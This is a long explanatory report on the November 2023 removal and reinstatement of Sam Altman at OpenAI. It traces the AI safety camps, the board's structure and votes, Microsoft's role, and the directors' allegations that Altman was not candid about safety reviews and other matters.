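# OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis and its effect on the divisions within AI safety

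## The camps, the board and OpenAI's structure before November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the charity that controlled it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and by 22 November Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats. Two of those directors had ties to the field of AI safety, and people in that field still disagree about the episode's lessons for working with AI companies. Their disagreement dates from the mid-2010s, when OpenAI was a small charity and people who feared advanced AI had to decide whether to help build it.

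### AI safety, effective altruism and the two camps

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of the safety people in this report worry that companies may build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want. Researchers call this the alignment problem. In a 2022 survey reported by The New Atlantis, experts gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Nobody can check that estimate, but it shows that the fear had spread well beyond a fringe.

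In a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of two rival companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed it.

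Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. It overlaps with AI safety but is distinct from it, and it supplied much of the field's early money and staff. The Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, described EA as one of the first communities to take the power and danger of AI seriously. The movement's reasoning was that if a catastrophe would be large enough, even a modest reduction in its probability is worth a great deal of money. Open Philanthropy (2017), an early funder based in San Francisco and led by Holden Karnofsky, wrote that it was willing to invest a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

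People who shared the worry disagreed about whether to work with the companies building the most powerful systems. Some, the lab-aligned safety people, took jobs at these companies, or advised or funded them, because they thought a safety researcher would have more say inside a company than outside it. Others, the independent safety people, stayed in nonprofits, universities and policy groups or worked alone. Many of them suspected that hiring safety researchers would make a company look safer without making it safer.

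The camps overlapped. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. People in both camps often had the same funder and lived in the same city, and some shared a house. But the camps had made different bets, and the largest bet on the companies came in 2017.

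### Open Philanthropy's seat on the board

In early 2017, OpenAI was a charity with about 60 staff. It approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and the foundation instead proposed $30 million in general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years, with Karnofsky joining the board of directors. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

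Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It reasoned that, if transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk and did no frontier research. The foundation thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations most likely to have this influence. A funder close to one of them could encourage safety research inside it, make such research more respectable elsewhere, and get to know the leading researchers. Since nobody could plan ten years ahead in AI, being close would also leave the foundation better placed to react to whatever happened.

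Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week, sit in on staff meetings, and argue for alignment research, early analysis of policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged differences with OpenAI. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly, while the foundation thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 the foundation knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but said it would not be surprised if new ones arose.

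It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI, which received the money.

That spring, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something other than money, most obviously approval. In his view, Open Philanthropy was vouching for OpenAI as a safety project by taking the seat. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, which he read as a slight to their recipients.

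The first step of this argument now looks weak. By OpenAI's own figure, reported in The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (November 2023), about $130 million of its original $1 billion in pledges ever arrived, so $30 million was a serious contribution. The comparison with the rest of the field holds up better. In October 2017 the foundation made a general grant of $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the alignment problem at a distance from the companies, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). That was an eighth of what OpenAI received over the same length of time. Hoffman was also right that approval was part of the exchange. Open Philanthropy itself listed greater legitimacy for safety work among its aims, and a funder that gains standing from its association with a company will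 generally give the company some standing in return.

The foundation planned to judge the partnership later by whether it had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Outsiders had little means of judging this, because a director's private attempt to talk an executive out of something leaves no public trace, whether or not it succeeds. People could therefore go on believing or disbelieving in the board-seat strategy for years without much evidence either way.

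### A company beneath the charity

OpenAI was only a charity when Karnofsky joined its board. In 2019, its leaders concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power and researchers they needed. They kept the charity, OpenAI, Inc., and created a for-profit company beneath it that could take investors' money.

According to *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI capped those investors' returns at 100 times their original investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the charity. A later rule change let the cap grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

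The nonprofit's board of directors controlled the company. When OpenAI announced the new structure, it wrote that the company's primary legal duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake. A large purple box at the start of the paperwork highlighted this. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that later opposed OpenAI's attempts to change the structure, says the company's operating agreement also put the mission ahead of profit.

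The directors were also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The decision had large financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. The board may have had less discretion in practice than on paper. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025) notes that the two companies may have agreed on a simpler definition for their contract, under which AGI is a product that generates $100 billion in profits.

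Microsoft was by far OpenAI's most important investor. It pledged $1 billion in 2019, along with cloud computing services, and put in another $10 billion in 2023. By the time of the crisis, Fortune (2023) reported, its investment had reached $13 billion, but it still had no seat on the board. How much control the investment gave Microsoft is open to dispute. In January, when the last deal was new, another article in Fortune (2023) described its terms as in effect handing Microsoft control of OpenAI until it had recovered its capital and more. Microsoft had no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it had a large claim on OpenAI's future income, and OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers.

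The directors owed Microsoft no duty to protect its investment. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the general rule to a jury in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he testified that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They oversee the officers without managing the organisation themselves, and they may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for this testimony, but these points are standard American nonprofit law. Nobody at OpenAI had yet tested whether a board could use this power against the wishes of the staff and the main investor.

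OpenAI changed this arrangement in October 2025, when it completed a recapitalization that its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone*.

### The departures that produced Anthropic

By the end of 2020, a large part of OpenAI's safety-minded staff had given up on the company. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, left with Daniela Amodei and nearly a dozen others, and they founded Anthropic as a competitor.

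People close to the split have given different reasons for it. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, and Altman said he looked forward to working with them. Five months later the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the split, attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment. Matuschak quotes the article in *Anthropic AI*, a page of personal notes.

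The Wall Street Journal's account in To Vima is much longer and more personal. It draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, many of whom presumably have an interest in defending one side. In 2017 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay after Altman promised that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. There were also fights over who could work on the language models and who got credit for them.

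In early 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, and named another executive as his source. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said so. Before leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which hope to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He thought the best mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

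Commerce appears in all of these accounts, including OpenAI's own, so it was probably a real cause. Only the Journal's account describes the quarrels over power and credit in detail, but those details are specific enough that safety cannot have been the only cause. Some of the quarrels were also about Altman's honesty with colleagues, a complaint that was raised again in 2023.

The departures split the lab-aligned camp. Anthropic's founders still believed in working at the frontier of AI, but no longer believed they could do it properly at OpenAI, so they set up their own company. They later gave a body of trustees the power to elect some of its directors. Christiano left OpenAI as well, in 2021. Some independent safety people were more critical of the founders, who had done much to make possible the direction they objected to at OpenAI. Amodei had helped to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3,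 and OpenAI built its first commercial product on GPT-3.

The split also put Karnofsky in an odd position, because he sat on OpenAI's board and was by then married to a founder of a rival.

### The six directors

Karnofsky's seat went to Helen Toner. OpenAI (2021) announced the appointment on 8 September 2021 and described her as director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. Toner had studied the AI industry in China and had earlier advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy at Open Philanthropy. The three-year grant from 2017 had ended by then, but the seat still went to someone from the same circle. OpenAI's leaders presented this as an advantage, with Altman praising Toner's emphasis on safety and Brockman her thinking about long-term risks.

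Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, had been a director since November 2018. In a passage reposted as *Tasha McCauley*, the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author follows this community closely, traced Toner's seat to the grant but could not say how McCauley got hers. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* mentions her ties to effective altruism. Critics used such ties against both women in November 2023.

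Several directors left in quick succession before the crisis, shrinking the board to six. Fan and Nguyen, in a Harvard law journal, list Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo. Altman (chief executive), Brockman (president) and Sutskever (chief scientist) were founders who worked at the company. The other three were independent directors, whom OpenAI did not employ. D'Angelo had co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora and, according to *Tasha McCauley*, had never explicitly identified with effective altruism or with the movement concerned about AI risk. So at most two of the six came from the EA world. Sutskever cared a great deal about the dangers of advanced AI, but he was an insider who had been at OpenAI for eight years.

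In a video deposition that the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw in 2026, McCauley said she had at first been "cautiously optimistic" about the structure, Piedmont Exedra reported, because she thought OpenAI's founders had built it to withstand pressure from investors. But the independent directors did not work in the building, and they knew mostly what the executives told them. According to McCauley, the structure could work only if the leadership kept the board informed.

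## The removal and return of Sam Altman, 17 to 22 November 2023

Nine people sat on the board of OpenAI's charity early in 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn (not the Hoffman who criticised the 2017 grant), Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The remaining six did not replace them. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* noted that six was an unusually small number for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. With a board of that size, four members could remove the chief executive without warning him.

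### Four signatures out of six

The charity's bylaws of January 2016, which appear in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the directors the corporation's legal "members" as well. Members of a nonprofit have roughly the powers of a company's shareholders, including electing and removing directors. OpenAI's members could remove a director with or without cause. They could do so without a meeting or notice if the number who signed a written consent would have been enough to carry the vote at a meeting with every member present.

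With nine directors, a majority required five signatures, one more than the four people who eventually acted (Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) could have provided. With six directors, four signatures were enough, so the three independent directors could not act without Sutskever unless Altman or Brockman joined them.

To dismiss Altman as chief executive, the board had to either hold a meeting, with 48 hours' notice to every director, or get every director's written consent. Altman was a director, so he would have found out beforehand. But if the other four directors first used their powers as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board, they would be the whole board and could dismiss Altman by unanimous written consent the same day.

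Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that all four signed a document on 16 November ending Altman's employment and naming Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. That fits the 2016 rules. Those rules capped the board at seven, so OpenAI had probably amended them by 2023, and the exact procedure may have differed.

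Sutskever waited to act until the make-up of the board allowed Altman's removal, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit. When one of OpenAI's lawyers asked what he was waiting for, he answered, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but would not call this planning, because it had not been feasible before the "rapid departures" from the board. At the trial in May 2026, he also said that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

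In autumn 2023, Altman wanted Toner off the board over a paper she had co-written. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment reposted by Willison (2023), argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. Altman would have had that majority, three to two, only if Sutskever sided with him and Brockman. He had some reason to expect this, since Sutskever, by his own testimony, had at one point supported Toner's departure. Gwern's suggestion that Altman wanted Toner removed to gain a majority is a guess.

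OpenAI has since made it harder to dismiss its chief executive. Its October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the commercial company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), which is based on an analysis by Musk's expert witness David Schizer.

### Friday and Saturday

The plan depended on secrecy. Sutskever sent a 52-page memo about Altman to only the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". But because the directors kept the plan secret, they could not find out how the staff or Microsoft would react. They told Murati about the plan on Thursday evening. She phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before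 Altman heard the news, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Scott wrote to colleagues that she sounded as if a truck had run her over.

At noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him. They immediately published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. At a staff meeting two hours later, Sutskever defended the decision.

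The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, though he was still president of the company. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, who led research, and a handful of other researchers. Scott heard that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

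Microsoft's first public response was mild. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, published on Friday, Nadella (2023) assured customers that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and access to everything it needed. He said he was committed to "Mira and the team" and did not mention Altman. But he was already in touch with Altman privately, and at 7:42 on Saturday morning he texted to ask if Altman was free. Altman was on a call with the board, so Nadella asked him to ring afterwards because he had "one idea".

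By that evening the proposed subsidiary had a name, Microsoft RAI Inc., in which RAI stood for "responsible artificial intelligence". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the papers were ready to file when the state office opened on Monday, and that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". Nadella forwarded the message to Altman, who replied "kk".

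While the directors were discussing Altman's return with him, they were also looking for a way to do without him. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner told the other directors on Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested it. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He said the talks ended almost at once. This account relies on one participant's memory two years later, and the OpenAI lawyer questioning him had an obvious interest in linking the board to a competitor.

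A merger would probably have needed Microsoft's agreement anyway. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire also found among the exhibits, Microsoft's investment gave it the right to approve changes to the commercial company's structure, including any merger or dissolution.

### Sunday night

The directors chose Murati to hold the company together, but she did not want the role on their terms. She had given Sutskever most of the screenshots in his memo, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. But Murati did not tell the staff about her involvement in the complaints, and by Sunday she was working to bring Altman back. In testimony quoted by Field, Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising "that she was the wind". Murati says that her complaints were about management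 and that she had wanted Altman to lead more clearly.

Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new arrangement, but that he and Nadella had already told D'Angelo it would not work. Later, while Murati was meeting the board, Altman asked whether things looked good or bad. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had gone through their reasons with her and would not take him back. Altman asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him.

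Murati, as interim chief executive, had by then rehired Altman on her own authority, and D'Angelo knew it. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. At least two other technology executives had reportedly turned down the job. In a second statement, again without giving examples, the directors said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Nadella that she would not sign it.

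At the end of the weekend, the board still had legal control of OpenAI. It had heard Altman's demands, refused them and appointed its second chief executive in three days. Then Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. He also said in the statement that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft's job offer extended to every OpenAI employee.

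Until then, leaving OpenAI would have been expensive for its employees because much of their pay was in shares they did not yet fully own. They also had no obvious place to continue their work together. Microsoft offered to solve both problems. It estimated that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and the shares they would give up, as Nadella later confirmed in a deposition. It also had the computers that ran OpenAI's models.

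Nadella may have hoped never to pay the $25 billion, which was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. He testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and he had reasons to prefer the existing arrangement. According to GeekWire, he told the court that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and taken on a "massive dependency" on OpenAI. That dependency also meant he could not let the staff scatter, and he said the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. The directors therefore could not safely treat the offer as a bluff, and the staff had good reason to believe it.

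### Sutskever changes sides

On Monday 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees, by Fortune's count, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Murati's name was first. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman, signed too, and publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions".

Early that morning Murati texted Scott that they were close to having the board resign. He asked, "For real this time?" She answered that it seemed so because Sutskever had signed.

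Sutskever's explanation has been consistent with his actions. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified at the trial, according to the Israeli business site CTech. He also had a large stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. In his deposition he denied having worried about his shares on the Saturday after the firing. His denial covers only that day, and nobody can check it, but he had already put those shares at risk by voting to dismiss Altman.

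Sutskever also disagreed with Toner about what the mission required. He testified that at a meeting after the removal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. A threat by staff to leave could therefore persuade him before it persuaded Toner.

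The board still had a majority for the firing after Sutskever changed sides, because three of the four directors left after Altman and Brockman's departure had not changed their position. Under the 2016 bylaws, those three could have outvoted Sutskever or even removed him. But they had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, who had also defended the firing to the staff.

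By then the board's only remaining power was its votes. Altman had the support of almost the entire staff and of Microsoft, with its money and computers, and several investors wanted him back. Microsoft could have put pressure on OpenAI by withholding computing power, but GeekWire's account of the messages contains no such threat, and Microsoft's job offer made one unnecessary. A detailed public explanation might have won over some employees, or at least made them hesitate. The directors had 52 pages of allegations but had published only two short statements. Murati and Sutskever, the insiders best placed to support the allegations, had both signed the letter.

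The board lost between Sunday night and Monday morning, when the staff's threat to leave became believable. If the directors had held out after that, they would have kept control of the charity and its legal rights, but most of the people building its models would have gone to work for Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Altman's side still needed the consent of at least some of the sitting directors to replace the board, unless a court intervened, because only they could elect new directors. The directors used this to bargain over the terms.

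### The new board

By Tuesday 21 November the argument was about who would sit on the board. Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had a "positive update, ish" and that things looked reasonably good for a board of five. Shear was talking to the remaining directors. Altman then asked the Microsoft executives what they thought of possible members, and Smith joined the conversation.

The names remained secret until May 2026, when Musk's lawyers introduced an unredacted copy during Nadella's testimony. GeekWire reported that Scott's "strong, strong no" was for Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Scott also jokingly offered himself, and Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined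 the board the following year. Scott and Smith put forward about ten others, mostly current or former executives of companies such as Netflix, Airbnb and Coinbase.

That evening Altman proposed a board of three. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a seat on the board. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and that Altman's future would depend on him. The second point was fair, because D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and Taylor was acceptable to Altman's side, so Summers might well have the deciding vote. Altman disliked the arrangement too, but said he would accept it to save the company. He asked if the others could live with it, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

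GeekWire called Microsoft's part in this "something closer to a shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. The messages partly support both descriptions. Microsoft's executives objected to two people with ties to its competitors, and neither joined the board, but Summers did join despite their doubts about him. Musk's lawyers selected these exhibits to support his claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. The jury eventually sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

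One of those lawyers asked Nadella why none of his suggestions came from a safety background. He answered that he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". He had described the old board's handling of the firing as "amateur city", and told the court that he could never get a clear explanation from the directors, Courthouse News reported.

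OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday night in San Francisco, already 22 November on the east coast. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor became chair. Altman also agreed to an inquiry into the events behind his dismissal.

Fortune (2023) concluded that the side with the money had won, and that Microsoft could now expect fewer surprises from OpenAI and less attention from competition regulators than if it had hired the staff. Microsoft got most of what it wanted without paying the $25 billion. But its money had worked by ensuring that OpenAI's employees could leave at little financial cost, and the old directors still won concessions from Altman. They had not yet told the public what they believed he had been dishonest about.

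## What the dispute was about, according to insiders and outsiders

For months after the crisis, the public knew little about the board's reasons beyond its statement about Altman's candour. Some guessed that Altman had ignored a danger, and others that the directors had tried to take control of the company from him. The directors' explanations came out slowly. Toner gave her first long interview in May 2024, Sutskever testified in October 2025, New Yorker journalists described his memos in April 2026, and a jury in Oakland heard from most of the main participants a month later.

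Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all testified to roughly the same reason for firing Altman, that they could not trust what he told people. The dispute also involved safety, because several of the statements they objected to were about safety checks, and control, because Altman was trying to get one of them off the board. Of these three explanations, dishonesty has the best support as the directors' actual motive, but their evidence that Altman was dishonest was uneven.

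### The memo

Sutskever first took his complaints to the independent directors in conversation. D'Angelo, or possibly all three directors, then asked him to gather supporting screenshots, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He wrote on the first page of the resulting 52-page memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever also sent the directors a memo criticising Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had still not seen when they questioned Sutskever.

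Two New Yorker journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, later read the memos and counted about 70 pages, probably because they included the memo about Brockman. They found no single document that settled the matter. They also read notes that Dario Amodei had kept at OpenAI, and described the memos and notes together as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

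Much of Sutskever's memo is about how Altman managed people. In one episode, Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed, and Altman neither accepted nor rejected these demands. Sutskever thought they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. A later section is titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Someone could accept all these stories and still conclude that Altman was a chief executive who avoided conflict and let his deputies quarrel.

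Reuters reported that Sutskever said at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He reasoned that executives in such an environment do not have correct information, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. This is an indirect argument about safety, and it would hold even if every model OpenAI had released by 2023 was harmless. The leaders of a company building something dangerous need to know what is going on inside it, so a chief executive who tells colleagues different things does more harm there than at an ordinary software firm.

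### Safety checks and the launch of ChatGPT

One allegation in the memo was directly about safety. OpenAI had an internal panel, the deployment safety board, that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether the panel had to review GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of OpenAI's best model.

Murati later testified to this herself, saying Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need the panel's review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*).

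Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her about the lawyers' view. Farrow and Marantz reported that when she asked Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer at OpenAI, he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Altman's statement was therefore probably untrue, though it may have been an honest mistake. OpenAI told the New Yorker that the matter was not a big deal.

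Nobody has shown that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether it had, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, still asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. His opinion was based on Molo's assumptions, which go further than Murati's testimony.

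Farrow and Marantz also described two earlier episodes that better support the directors. In December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. An employee told McCauley that Microsoft had made an early ChatGPT available in India without finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had not mentioned this in the many hours he spent briefing the directors. Neither lapse led to a security crisis, but in both cases Altman had given the directors themselves wrong or incomplete information.

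According to the trial notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner testified that there is no clear-cut way to test whether an AI model is safe, because making one is "more like alchemy than chemistry". She thought the safety board's methods had started out slapdash and improved somewhat. A director in Washington who could not rely on the tests therefore depended on what the chief executive said about them.

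The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner learned about from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", and that it made her think Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him. Shivon Zilis, then a director, said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company.

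Zilis is not a neutral witness. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) noted that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But she had left the board before the firing, and she sent Altman a message of support when she heard about it. Her testimony makes it hard to dismiss the ChatGPT complaint as something Toner thought up afterwards. It is less clear how serious the complaint was, since chief executives often launch products without asking their directors first, and the directors kept Altman in his job for another year.

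Toner explained the delay by saying that each incident looked minor by itself. In her 2024 interview, she said that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation", but that all four directors eventually concluded they could not believe him. McCauley also described problems building up over time. In her deposition, she spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior executives, and of "repeated crisis events" that Altman's behaviour had caused. She said the board was hearing that other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty.

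Some of the concerns were about money. The departing directors wanted an investigation into whether Altman had concealed his financial interests, according to Farrow and Marantz. Zilis had worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a fusion energy company that had no product yet and counted both Altman and Brockman as investors. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had stayed out of decisions where appropriate. Such conflicts can concern any company's board and have little to do with the risk of human extinction.

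### Toner's paper and the fight over her seat

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Altman was furious. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's claim that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. She said the directors were already seriously discussing firing him by then, so she saw the episode as one more reason not to trust him.

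Sutskever sympathised with Altman about the paper, at least at first, and discussed Toner's possible departure with him. In his deposition, he could not remember what she had criticised, only that she had praised Anthropic. He called it a strange thing for her to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI.

One can agree with each of them in part. A director who publicly ranks her own company below a competitor gives the chief executive a fair reason to complain, and perhaps to ask for her resignation, but not to misrepresent what other directors think of her. Sutskever disapproved of the paper and still voted to dismiss Altman a few weeks later, so he can hardly have been voting to defend Toner's right to publish it.

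The quarrel is the main evidence for reading the crisis as a struggle over control. If Toner had left the board, the directors who opposed Altman would have lost one of their four votes. Sutskever had waited a long time for a board less friendly to Altman, which shows that at least one of them was paying attention to the vote count.

The struggle over board seats explains the timing of the firing much better than the reason for it. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal since well before the paper, and Toner and McCauley had complaints going back to 2022. In the autumn of 2023 they became able to act, and they risked soon losing the chance.

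### Evidence at second hand

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent part of Sutskever's deposition going through his memo page by page and asking how he knew what he had written. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots had come from Murati. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, and he had not checked it with Lightcap. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, and he had not asked Brockman about it.

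In the memo, Sutskever had suggested people for the directors to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had talked to them, and had never discussed it with the other directors. He had not spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between Altman and Murati that he described. When Eddy asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

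The directors had worried about Altman for a long time but had spent very little time testing the allegations against him. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" Murati, that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The lack of interviews could be defended on the ground that any of these people might have warned Altman, but Sutskever did not argue this. At the trial he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good".

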